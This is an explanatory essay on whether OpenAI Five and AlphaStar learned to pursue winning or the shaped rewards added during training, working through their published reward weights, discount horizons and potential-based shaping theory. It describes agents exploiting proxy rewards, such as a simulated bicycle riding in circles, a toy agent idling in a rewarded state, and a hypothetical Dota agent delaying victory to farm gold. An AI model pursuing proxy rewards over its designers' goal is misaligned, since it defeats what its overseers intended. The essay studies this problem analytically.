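# Whether Trained Game Agents Pursue the Win or the Rewards Added to Help Them Learn

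## The two agents and three answers to the question

In the late 2010s, OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play the team game Dota 2, and DeepMind built AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Both programs learned largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Both companies wanted an agent that wins matches, but neither trained its agent on match results alone. OpenAI also rewarded its agent for intermediate successes such as gaining gold and killing enemies, and DeepMind rewarded AlphaStar for following strategies sampled from human games. How well the finished agents played is a separate question from whether they played to win, played to collect the added rewards, or had no single aim at all.

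### The games and what counts as winning

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base and attack the other team's. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base, and killing them earns gold, which buys items that make a hero stronger. The first team to destroy the other's ancient, a structure inside its base, wins the match, even if it has less gold and fewer kills. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) puts a typical match at about 45 minutes. The agent OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 actions per hero in a match. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. The network collected gold, but hand-written rules decided which items to buy with it. OpenAI Five could play only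 17 of the game's 117 heroes. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG.

StarCraft II is usually played one against one. Each player picks one of three races, starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, and builds an army that can reach hundreds of units, while seeing only part of the map. A player who loses every building loses the match. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe matches that last around ten minutes and involve thousands of actions. Their agent, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, then improved by reinforcement learning against other agents. On the game's official online ladder, it reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

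### How such an agent learns

In Dota 2, a hero standing in its lane, one of the three paths between the bases, can either keep killing creeps for gold or leave to join four teammates who are about to attack an enemy tower. OpenAI (2018) noted in its first account of the system that control of the map often costs a team gold, because grouping up to take towers takes time.

The agent's policy is the rule that turns everything it has observed so far into a probability for each available action. For the hero in the lane it might give 70% to hitting another creep and 30% to walking away. In OpenAI Five the policy is a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers, and learning consists of adjusting them. The reward is a number that the training system computes at each step, for instance a small positive amount when the hero gains gold. What the learning method tries to increase is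 the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues use the formula H = T/(1 − γ) to convert it into a horizon, the span of game time over which future reward still counts substantially. T is the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. OpenAI Five's horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds during training.

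The horizon determines how much a distant victory counts for the hero in the lane. The gold arrives within seconds and counts almost in full, and the tower may fall in a minute or two. If victory is thirty minutes away, its reward keeps about one part in 22,000 of its weight at a horizon of 180 seconds, the default in Berner and colleagues' smaller experiments, and about 12% at 840 seconds. So with the shorter horizon, even a perfect maximizer of the return would join the attack for the tower's reward, because the victory adds almost nothing to the return. DeepMind avoided this by leaving the match result undiscounted in AlphaStar's training.

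A value function estimates the return that the agent can expect from its present situation. During training, the learning method compares the actual return with this estimate. If joining the attack led to a better return than predicted, the method raises the probability of joining in similar situations, and it lowers that probability if the return was worse. The value function is no longer needed after training, and Vinyals and colleagues note that AlphaStar played its matches without one.

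The training process also supplied the opponents. In self-play, an agent plays against itself, so its opponent matches its strength at every stage. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it no longer used. If its heroes stayed in their lanes too long, the opposing copy of the agent could take their towers. AlphaStar trained against a larger league, which included agents meant to find its weaknesses.

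Rewarding only the win makes it hard to work out which of many actions led to the result, a difficulty known as the credit-assignment problem. Suppose the hero joins the attack in the fifteenth minute and the team wins in the forty-fifth. The team may have won in spite of the attack. Each of the five heroes made about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess, and the result is the only feedback on all of them. Most single actions hardly affect the outcome, so their effect shows up only as a small average difference over a very large number of games. At the start of training, when the heroes walk aimlessly around the map, the result reflects almost nothing that either side did well.

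Rewarding only wins also posed a practical problem. OpenAI's system learned from pieces of play about 34 seconds long, because waiting for whole games would have left it learning from outdated data. A 45-minute match yields about 80 such pieces, and only the last contains the result. In the others, a system rewarded only for winning has to rely on the value function's estimate of how the match will end, which is poor early in training. A reward for gold or for damage to a tower comes soon after the action that earned it. Berner and colleagues give this as their reason for using a shaped reward, which adds rewards for intermediate events to speed up learning.

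### The wish, the training signal and the behaviour

Berner and colleagues at OpenAI write that they wanted a policy with the highest probability of beating professional players, but in practice they maximized a reward function that included additional signals. DeepMind researchers describe this kind of gap with three terms, which Analytics India Magazine summarizes. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is the blueprint they actually use, and the revealed specification is how the system behaves.

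The designers want the hero in the lane to join the attack whenever joining raises the chance of destroying the ancient. The shaped reward favours joining whenever the discounted rewards for the tower and everything after it exceed those for the creeps. The network's 159 million parameters and the observations it receives determine what the hero actually does.

That last item can differ from both others. Training tests a network only on the situations it meets, and many different internal rules would choose well in those situations but differ in others. Training also ends before the network reaches the best possible policy. OpenAI found a bug in the code of a version that had already beaten amateur teams. The bug gave a large negative reward for reaching level 25, which any designer would want a hero to do. A perfect maximizer of that signal would presumably have avoided level 25, and the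 agent still played well enough to beat its opponents.

Berner and colleagues list all of the roughly 16,000 values that OpenAI Five observed at each step. They include the team's gold, the heroes' health and the positions of visible units, but not the reward. The reward changed the network's weights during training, but during a match the network could respond only to the gold itself and not to the reward for gaining it.

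### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that the agent acts to win. It would choose actions based on how much they raise its chance of meeting the win condition (destroying the enemy's ancient in Dota 2, or all enemy buildings in StarCraft II), and would value gold or towers only as far as they raise that chance.

The second answer is that the agent acts to collect shaped reward. Given the network's inputs, this must mean that it pursues the events that training rewarded, such as gold, kills and towers as well as victory, and that it would keep pursuing gold, kills and towers even where they did not help it win. Each of these three is a proxy, a quantity that usually rises with the chance of winning but is not winning. For AlphaStar, the corresponding proxy is resemblance to a strategy sampled from human games.

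*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses an example with three states to show how badly an agent can do when it pursues rewards added to help it. The agent waits for a long time in a common state, where the reward is 0, passes through an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, and reaches a goal worth a large amount M, after which it starts again. Suppose a designer, hoping to help, gives the agent a reward of M/20 for each step it spends in the intermediate state. If a full circuit takes about a hundred steps, going for the goal earns roughly M/100 a step, while staying in the intermediate state earns M/20. The agent that maximizes the designer's reward therefore stays there forever and never reaches the goal. Its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst result possible. Marklund and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent being able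 to reach the goal only rarely but return to the intermediate state easily. Dota 2 partly shares these features, since players earn gold repeatedly but can win a match only once. However, a match ends at victory, while the process in the example never ends, and the paper proves the result only for that example. The result establishes that the second hypothesis could describe a badly behaved agent, but it is little evidence of whether that hypothesis describes OpenAI Five.

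The third hypothesis is that the network has learned many separate habits rather than a single objective. Examples include retreating when several enemies appear, gathering when a tower is weak, and hitting a creep that is about to die. On this view, training kept each habit because it tended to earn reward in the situations where it applies. The habits together win matches, although nothing in the network weighs outcomes against each other across all situations.

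People who study reinforcement learning disagree about which of these to expect in general. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, and argues that we should not expect training to produce one. His argument covers the family of methods that includes PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, records the opposing view of the pseudonymous writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that the rival hypotheses share a justification, because a system with any of these motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours.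 That seems right here too, so the success of training does not help us choose between them.

### What ordinary play leaves open, and what could settle it

Winning is not much help either. In odds form, Bayes' rule for the first two hypotheses reads:

P(win-seeking | play) / P(reward-collecting | play) = [P(win-seeking) / P(reward-collecting)] × [P(play | win-seeking) / P(play | reward-collecting)]

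The strength of the evidence depends entirely on the last ratio, which is close to 1 for ordinary winning play. Gold makes heroes stronger, kills temporarily remove defenders, and destroying towers opens the way to the ancient, so an agent that wants any of these for its own sake will play much like one that wants to destroy the ancient.

The hero in the lane shows how easy it is to read too much into a good move. OpenAI saw its agent give up gold for control of the map, and took this as support for the belief that it was "truly optimizing over a long horizon". It may well have been, but it also received shaped reward for taking towers. An agent pursuing shaped reward over a long horizon would therefore make the same sacrifice, and so would one that grouped up out of habit. Berner and colleagues similarly ask whether the agent plans to attack a tower or merely deals the most damage it can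 over the next few seconds.

Five kinds of observation could do better.

- States in which a proxy and the win conflict, such as an exposed ancient on one side and easy gold on the other. This is Turner's choice in Dota form. The tester has to work out beforehand what a collector of shaped reward would do, since the reward also pays for winning and may favour the ancient as well. For AlphaStar the equivalent is a sampled human strategy that loses to what the opponent is building.
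- Play once the result is all but settled. When every sensible course wins, an agent that cares only about the result has little reason to prefer one to another, and other influences on its behaviour may show, such as chasing kills. Habits could produce the same chase, though, and with discounting even a win-seeking agent has some reason to finish quickly.
- Unfamiliar situations. An agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but spends them on gold that no longer helps would display retained proxy behaviour; one that simply plays badly there reveals little about its aims. OpenAI randomized the heroes' starting levels, gold, speed and items in training, which makes a truly unfamiliar state harder to construct.
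- Changed rewards. Training a fresh agent without the payment for gold shows how much that payment mattered to learning. The result is a different agent, however, and if it still gathers gold the reason may be that gold wins games.
- Interventions on the network: altering the part of its internal state that tracks, say, the chance of victory, and watching whether its actions change. OpenAI once carried out a crude intervention by accident. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same. Winning and shaped reward can evidently move separately in a trained agent, at least by a little, but nobody could explain why zero was special, and the episode leaves open which of the two,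 if either, the agent's choices were following.

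## The rewards each agent was trained on

OpenAI's developers wrote the reward for OpenAI Five at the start of the project, using their knowledge of Dota 2, and made only small changes afterwards. In 2018, OpenAI described it as mostly the figures that human players watch to judge how they are doing, such as net worth, kills and deaths. DeepMind's list of rewards for AlphaStar was much shorter. An agent that pursued its training rewards for their own sake would play very differently under these two designs. OpenAI Five's published reward values are detailed enough to work out roughly how such an agent would play Dota 2.

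### What earned reward in Dota 2

Experience is a running score that raises a hero's level and makes its abilities stronger. Barracks are buildings in the enemy base, and destroying them strengthens the attacker's own creeps. The Aegis is an item that brings its holder back to life once, and a team gets it by killing Roshan, a powerful monster that belongs to neither side. A last hit is the blow that kills a creep and earns the gold for it.

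The table shows the main reward weights that Berner and colleagues published and their values 30 minutes into a match, when a time factor has reduced every weight except the one for winning.

| Event | Who receives it | At the start | At 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | every hero on the team | 5 | 5 |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to none | every hero on the team | 5 | 1.08 |
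| Destroying a barracks | every hero on the team | 6 | 1.30 |
| Destroying a tower, depending on its position | every hero on the team | 2.25 to 4.5 | 0.49 to 0.97 |
| Gaining the Aegis | every hero on the team | 5 | 1.08 |
| Gaining 1,000 gold (0.006 a unit) | the hero | 6 | 1.30 |
| Gaining 1,000 experience (0.002 a unit) | the hero | 2 | 0.43 |
| Dying | the hero | −1 | −0.22 |
| Killing an enemy hero | the hero | −0.6 | −0.13 |
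| Making a last hit | the hero | −0.16 | −0.03 |

Only the ratios between these numbers matter, because the training system rescaled all rewards by their typical spread before learning from them.

The negative numbers for kills and last hits are corrections. A kill already brings the hero a lot of gold and experience, and the developers thought the total reward was too high. If a kill early in the match yields 300 gold and 300 experience, the hero receives 1.8 for the gold and 0.6 for the experience, loses 0.6 through the correction, and ends up with 1.8. The corrected total for a last hit is about 0.4. Training therefore rewarded kills only through the gold and experience they yield. If OpenAI Five had come to value kills for their own sake, it would have had to learn this from those rewards.

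A hero loses reward as its health falls and regains it as it heals, with the last part of its health carrying the most reward. It loses about 0.56 when it falls from full health to half, and about 1.44 when it falls from half to zero. If it recovers from the damage, it regains all the reward it lost, before time weighting and discounting. By contrast, a hero receives reward when it gains gold and keeps that reward even after spending or losing the gold. For towers and barracks, the team earns two-thirds of the reward gradually as the building loses health and the remaining third when it falls, so an attack that damages a building without destroying it still earns some reward.

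Most of the 2018 weights were the same as those in the table, including the total of 10 for destroying the ancient and the totals for towers and barracks. The 2018 list had a bonus of 0.16 for a last hit, where the later list has a deduction. It had no entry for the Aegis because OpenAI had not yet added Roshan to the version of the game its agent played.

A change to the time factor mattered more. As the developers described it in 2018, the factor reduced every reward, including the one for winning, so a victory after 45 minutes earned about 1.0 instead of 10. The reward for gold shrank by the same proportion, so winning was worth as much as roughly 1,700 gold at any stage of the match. In the later version, the 5 for winning keeps its full value, while the 5 for the ancient's health still shrinks. At 45 minutes they add up to 5.5, as much as about 9,100 gold. Although the two lists of rewards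 look nearly identical, winning a long match is worth far more relative to gold in the later version.

### The opponents' share and the clock

The training system subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. OpenAI said this was meant to stop the agents from finding situations that benefit both sides, which is a risk in self-play because the same network usually controls both teams. Without the subtraction, both teams could avoid fighting and farm, which in Dota 2 means killing creeps for gold, and collect reward steadily for as long as the match lasted. With it, a hero gains reward from gold only by earning it faster than the enemy heroes do on average.

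The subtraction also creates rewards that are not on the list. When a hero dies, its reward of −1 lowers its team's average by 0.2, so each of the five opposing heroes gains 0.2. When a team destroys a tower, its opponents receive a negative reward, which they can avoid by defending the tower. The effect on winning is larger, since the winners receive 5 each and the losers −5 each, a difference of 10.

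The clock enters through a factor that shrinks by 40% every ten minutes:

reward counted = reward earned × 0.6^(T/10 minutes)

T is the time since the match began. Heroes struggle to kill a single creep early in a match but grow strong enough to kill many with one ability later. Berner and colleagues found that without a correction, learning would concentrate on the late game because most of the reward is there. They applied the factor to every reward except the one for winning or losing. Destroying a barracks is nominally worth 6 and winning is worth 5, but the factor makes the barracks worth less than the win from about the fourth minute, long before any team is likely to destroy one.

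### Gold against victory

Over a whole match, the reward for gold is large. Take a hero that earns 600 gold a minute for 30 minutes, or 18,000 gold. At full weight this would bring a reward of 108. With the time factor it comes to

0.006 × 600 × ∫₀³⁰ 0.6^(t/10) dt ≈ 3.6 × 15.3 ≈ 55.

If the opponents earn the same amount of gold, the subtraction cancels the reward for it. If they earn a tenth less, each hero on the leading team keeps about 5.5, slightly more than the 5 for winning. It is perhaps fairer to compare the gap between being a tenth ahead and a tenth behind, which is about 11, with the gap between winning and losing, which is 10. Either way, a modest lead in gold earns about as much reward as winning the match. Nothing suggests that the developers aimed for this balance.

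That sum leaves out discounting. In 2018, OpenAI stated the discount as a half-life, the delay after which a reward counts half as much, and lengthened it from 46 seconds to five minutes during that training run. A half-life is about 0.69 times the horizon, so the final horizon of 840 seconds corresponds to a half-life of nearly ten minutes. OpenAI trained its second agent, Rerun, from scratch in 2019 on the final version of the environment and raised the horizon from 180 seconds to 360. The next table shows how much of the reward of 5 for winning is left after discounting, calculated as 5 × e^(−delay/horizon).

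| Time until the win | Horizon 180 s | Horizon 360 s | Horizon 840 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| 5 minutes | 0.94 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 minutes | 0.18 | 0.94 | 2.4 |
| 20 minutes | 0.006 | 0.18 | 1.2 |

A hero's choices usually change only the odds of winning. Suppose a fight at minute 30 would raise a team's chance of winning ten minutes later from 50% to 60%. Winning and losing differ by 10 in reward, so the extra ten percentage points are worth 1.0 before discounting, 0.49 with the long horizon and 0.04 with the short horizon of 180 seconds. One unit of gold at that stage of the match brings a reward of about 0.0013. The better odds are therefore worth about 380 gold to each hero with the long horizon, or 38 seconds of income at 600 gold a minute. With the short horizon they are worth 28 gold, less than three seconds of income. An agent that maximized this return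 with the short horizon would almost never take the fight just to improve its chance of winning.

By the same arithmetic, an agent pursuing shaped reward would sometimes delay destroying an exposed ancient. Suppose a team can destroy an undamaged ancient whenever it likes, and each of its heroes can farm 600 gold a minute while the opponents are trapped in their base and earn nothing. At minute 30, finishing at once brings 5 for the win and 1.08 for the ancient's health, or about 6.1 in total. Farming for a minute before finishing brings about 6.3 at the long horizon, because the extra gold adds more reward than the delay takes away. The agent would keep farming until about minute 42, when the time factor has made the reward for gold too small to justify waiting.

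With a horizon of 180 seconds, the collector does the opposite and finishes immediately, because a minute's delay would cut its total from 6.1 to about 5.0. Long horizons are commonly described as making an agent care about winning, and they do give weight to a distant victory. They also make an agent more patient about a victory within reach, which leaves it time to collect other things.

However, farming has only a small advantage over finishing. That advantage disappears if waiting adds even a 2% or 3% risk of losing the match. If the trapped opponents still earn half as much gold as the attackers, the switch from farming to finishing comes at about minute 24 instead of 42. Destroying the ancient promptly is therefore weak evidence that an agent is a win-seeker, since a collector would do the same under most realistic conditions. Hesitation in a won position before minute 40 would be stronger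 evidence that the agent is a collector, provided that the position really was safe.

### Team spirit

Each hero has its own reward, so the training system also had to settle how much a hero should gain from what its teammates do. OpenAI controlled this with a parameter called team spirit, written τ, which ranges from 0 to 1. If ρᵢ is what hero i has earned itself and mean(ρ) is the average over the five heroes on the team, the reward that hero i receives is

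rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τ · mean(ρ)

At τ = 0 each hero receives only what it has earned. At τ = 1 all five receive the same average.

A sacrifice shows the effect. Hero A holds off the enemy and dies, at a cost of 1, and this lets hero B escape with gains worth 2. The other three heroes earn nothing. The team has earned 1 in total, or 0.2 per hero. Leaving everything else aside, hero A receives

−(1 − τ) + 0.2τ = −1 + 1.2τ,

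which is positive only when τ is above 0.83. At τ = 0.3, where both OpenAI Five and Rerun started, hero A receives −0.64, so learning would discourage the sacrifice. At 0.8, where Rerun ended, it receives −0.04, still just short of worthwhile. At 1.0, where OpenAI Five ended, heroes A and B both receive 0.2.

Berner and colleagues wanted τ to end at 1 because they cared about the success of the whole team. They started it lower to speed up learning. At τ = 1, a hero receives a fifth of the reward each teammate earns, so most of its reward has nothing to do with its own actions, and it takes longer to learn how to hit creeps or survive a fight.

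A high τ also makes winning count for more relative to the gold a hero gains alone. A hero that gains 1,000 gold at the start of a match receives a reward of 6 at τ = 0 but 1.2 at τ = 1, when the other 4.8 goes to its teammates. The reward for winning is 5 in both cases because every hero receives it, so relative to a hero's own gold, the win counts for five times as much at τ = 1. The balance does not change when all five heroes gain gold equally, because each also receives a share of its teammates' rewards. If each gains 1,000 gold, each receives 6 whatever τ is.

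Full team spirit aligns a hero with the team's shaped reward rather than with the win. The formula redistributes reward within the team without changing the team's average. Five perfectly cooperative reward collectors with the long horizon would still leave the exposed ancient standing at minute 30. When OpenAI Five's heroes gave things up for one another, they showed that training had taught them to value the team's reward over their own. Team spirit doesn't determine whether they valued that reward as a means to winning.

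### AlphaStar's result and its sampled strategies

AlphaStar received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of the match. Vinyals and colleagues applied no discount, "to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games". A win in the eighth minute counts the same as one in the thirtieth, and AlphaStar earns no reward along the way for things like collecting gold, so it has no reward-based reason to hurry or delay. If AlphaStar delayed in a won position, that would be consistent with caring only about the result, whereas the same delay by OpenAI Five would not be.

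The opponents also affected what the result measured. AlphaStar's main agents, the ones that later played on the ladder, played half of their training games against past players from the league, with harder opponents chosen more often. Each opponent was weighted by (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating it and p is a positive constant. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats nine times in ten. The agents were therefore rewarded for winning, but mostly against opponents they still had trouble beating.

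DeepMind added human strategies because an agent rewarded only for the game's result would not have discovered enough of the game. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries flying units, it uses them badly at first and loses more, so it goes back to ground units before learning what flying units can do. Building flying units and using them well takes thousands of correct decisions in a row, which random experimentation will almost never produce.

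DeepMind extracted a summary called the strategy statistic, z, from recorded human games. It consists of the build order, which is the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and the cumulative statistics, which list the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present during the game. In training, AlphaStar often received a randomly sampled z as an input alongside its observations, and it could earn pseudo-rewards for playing as z described.

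For the build order, the pseudo-reward used the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into another. Shortened to five entries, a human build order for the Protoss race might be:

pylon, gateway, assimilator, nexus, cybernetics core

The gateway produces soldiers, and the nexus is a second base, which pays off only later. Now the agent's scouts see an opponent preparing an early attack. The agent builds a second gateway where the human built the nexus:

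pylon, gateway, assimilator, gateway, cybernetics core

One replacement turns the first list into the second, so the edit distance is 1, and the agent has lost a little of the reward for following the strategy. If it had built everything on the human's list but put the cybernetics core before the nexus, the distance would be 2. The measure thus counts this change of order as a larger departure than leaving out the second base. It reflects how closely the lists match, regardless of whether a departure was wise.

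For the cumulative statistics, DeepMind used the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two lists of the same length differ. If each entry records only whether something appeared, 30 stalkers count the same as three. In that case, if the human had stalkers, the blink upgrade and immortals, and the agent had stalkers, the blink upgrade and observers, the distance would be two, because the lists differ on immortals and observers.

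Each type of pseudo-reward was active in training with a probability of 25%. If the two were drawn independently, both were inactive about 56% of the time and both were active about 6% of the time. When the build-order reward was inactive, the agent lost no pseudo-reward by building the second gateway. When it was active, the agent had to give up some resemblance to survive the attack. What a perfect maximizer would do then depends on the weight of the pseudo-reward relative to the result. Vinyals and colleagues describe the overall training loss as a weighted sum but don't state the weights there, and they refer to pseudocode for the algorithm's details. A calculation like the one for gold and victory in Dota 2 would therefore require an assumption about the weights. The design shows only that an agent that valued resemblance enough would build the nexus and lose.

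AlphaStar's training system kept a separate value function for the match result and for each pseudo-reward. One estimated how the match would end, another estimated how closely the agent would follow the build order, and the system compared each reward with its own estimate. All the resulting corrections went into the same policy network, which produced a single set of action probabilities. The agent used those probabilities to choose between actions such as building a gateway or a nexus, so the separate value functions don't show that it had distinct drives to win and to imitate.

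### The pull towards human play

AlphaStar's training contained one more influence, which had no connection to any event in the game. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind added a cost for moving away from the action probabilities of the earlier, human-imitating network. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence the name KL penalty. In one common form, for an agent that gives action a the probability p(a) where the human-imitating network gives it q(a), the divergence is

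KL = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a)/q(a)),

summed over all available actions.

If the imitating network gives the nexus a probability of 70% and the second gateway 30%, an agent with the same probabilities has a divergence of 0. The divergence is 0.09 if the agent gives each 50%, and 0.79 if it gives the nexus 10% and the gateway 90%. The penalty is therefore very small for small departures from human habits and disproportionately larger for large ones. The agent can still learn to make an unusual move nearly every time, but only if the move improves its results enough to outweigh the penalty.

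The KL penalty draws the agent towards what human players tend to do in the situation at hand, rather than towards one particular game by one player, as a pseudo-reward does. It applied whether or not a pseudo-reward was active. The penalty is therefore a poor fit for the idea of a proxy that the agent might pursue. It can make a network play more like a human without giving it that goal, just as a person can have an accent without wanting one.

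The human data left traces that have little to do with winning. AlphaStar could select groups of units anywhere on the map, with more freedom than human players have. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit this in practice, which they attribute to the influence of human play. An agent that aimed only at victory, and was free to find any means to it, might have been expected to use the advantage. The third hypothesis, a collection of learned habits, easily explains why AlphaStar did not. But a win-seeking agent that had never discovered the advantage would behave the same way, so the observation is weak evidence against the first hypothesis.

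### Inputs that can be switched off

AlphaStar played its ladder matches with the unconditional policy, so the network received no sampled strategy (z). DeepMind had prepared it for this by setting z to zero 10% of the time in the imitation stage and by letting the agent choose its own strategy during part of reinforcement learning. Without z, the agent had no particular build order to match, so even if it had learned to treat z as an instruction, it had none to carry out in those matches.

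This makes AlphaStar's added rewards unusually easy to examine. A tester can give the same network a z that suits the position, a z that loses to what the opponent is building, or no z at all, and compare what it does. If the agent follows the losing z to defeat rather than abandoning it, it has learned to put matching z above winning, at least in that situation. Switching z off does not undo the training, because the pseudo-rewards, the KL penalty and the match result all changed the same weights. A preference for building a second base early, for example, could remain even without a z.

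OpenAI Five had no comparable input for gold or towers. Its learning method increased a single sum of rewards, which included those for gold and towers in every game from the first day. There were two small exceptions, which give some idea of what OpenAI could have done differently.

One was the lane assignment. During development, the five heroes had started moving around one lane as a group and fighting whoever came. This earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because they gave up the resources in the other lanes. The developers then assigned each hero at random to some of the lanes and, until a random point in the game, penalized it for leaving them. The penalty was 0.15 a second, so a hero lost slightly more reward for seven seconds in the wrong lane than for dying at the start of a match. But the network received its assignment as an input, and for evaluation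 matches OpenAI set the assignments to allow every lane. Like z, the lane assignment set a requirement through an input, so the developers could remove the requirement by changing the input.

The other exception was team spirit (τ). Berner and colleagues briefly drew τ at random from four values in each training game and let the network observe which one applied, hoping that it would explore both selfish and selfless styles of play. They saw no benefit and fixed the input at one value. The 128 learned numbers that encoded this input stayed in the network, and a team member later set them to zero while debugging. Had OpenAI kept the four values, a tester could have set the finished agent's input to a selfish or selfless value and watched whether it still made sacrifices.

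Nobody did the same with the weight on gold. A tester could not tell whether an agent pursues gold for its own sake by blanking out the number that shows the network a hero's gold. That number also helps predict how strong the hero will soon be and whether its team should fight, so an agent that pursued only the win would also play worse without it.

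## When added rewards leave the best strategy unchanged

Adding a reward for progress can change which behaviour earns the most. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in the lecture slides of Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned reward on the part of each lap that took it nearer the goal and was not penalized on the rest.

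OpenAI's rewards for gold and towers could in principle mislead an agent in the same way. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which added rewards can never mislead an agent like this.

### The rule and why it works

The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher in more promising situations. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

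F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor from the agent's own return. This is potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies with F are exactly the best policies without it. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Leaving discounting aside, each metre towards the goal would then earn as much as each metre away from it costs, and a full circle would earn nothing.

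The proof adds up the extra rewards along a route. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))].

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. Every state between the first and the last cancels in this way, which leaves

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does next. The other term shrinks to zero if the process runs forever with γ below 1, and it is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. In both cases the added rewards change every route's total by the same amount, so the best route stays the best.

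A small example has three states: start, halfway and goal. From the start, the agent can only move to halfway. From halfway, it can either move to the goal, which earns 10 and ends the episode, or return to the start. The discount factor is 0.9. One designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move from start to halfway. Another gives halfway a potential of 3 and the other two states a potential of 0. Moving to halfway then adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the reward, and leaving it in either direction subtracts 3.

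| Route | Return with no added reward | With the flat bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Back to the start once, then to the goal | 7.3 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

With the flat bonus, the agent does best if it never reaches the goal, like the bicycle. The potential gives exactly the same returns as the original problem because the start has a potential of 0. Any other starting potential would shift all three returns by the same amount.

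Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potentials in reinforcement learning with those in physics. A hiker who returns to the car park has gained no height overall, whichever path she took. They also stress that rewards based on a potential leave the best strategy unchanged however the environment responds to the agent's actions. This would have helped OpenAI, because Dota 2's publisher kept updating the game during training, and such rewards would not have changed the best strategy in any version.

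Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The guarantee holds for any potential, but a good one speeds up learning. According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the return the best policy would earn from each state, which for a game is close to the chance of winning. In one experiment he describes, an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before it can finish, and the potential rises with each flag. Towers and barracks are similar milestones in Dota 2, where a team usually has to break through several of them to reach the ancient.

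### The last state and the other players

Because matches end, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) can change which strategy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One earns nothing but has a potential of 1,000, while the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so for any γ above about 0.1 it prefers the state that earns nothing. Setting the potential of whatever state an episode ends in to zero fixes this, because on its last step the agent then loses all the potential it has built up.

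In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, the best policy also depends on what opponents do. The usual standard for such games is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the guarantee to equilibria. The proof holds the other players' policies fixed and applies the same cancellation to one player at a time, so if no player could gain by changing its policy before shaping, none can afterwards. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) reached the result independently and, as Grześ reports, showed that each player may have its own potential.

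But a game may have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two agents in a simple game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents earn 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they pick different ones. Without shaping, they learned to earn the 10 in 72% of cases. A potential that favoured coordination raised this to 100%. One that favoured the −10 state lowered it to 0%, but the agents still settled for the safe 9, which is also an equilibrium. Agents learned to end up in the −10 state only when they received flat bonuses, including 30 for entering it.

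In a contest between two sides where one's gain is the other's loss, each side's expected result is the same in every equilibrium, so it matters less which one they reach. But the five heroes of a Dota 2 team have to coordinate with one another, much like the two agents in the experiment, so even shaping that leaves the best strategy unchanged could steer them towards a poor way of playing together.

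### OpenAI Five's reward against the conditions

Berner and colleagues write that they modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping and that its guarantees do not apply. They don't say which conditions fail, but readers can check using the published weights.

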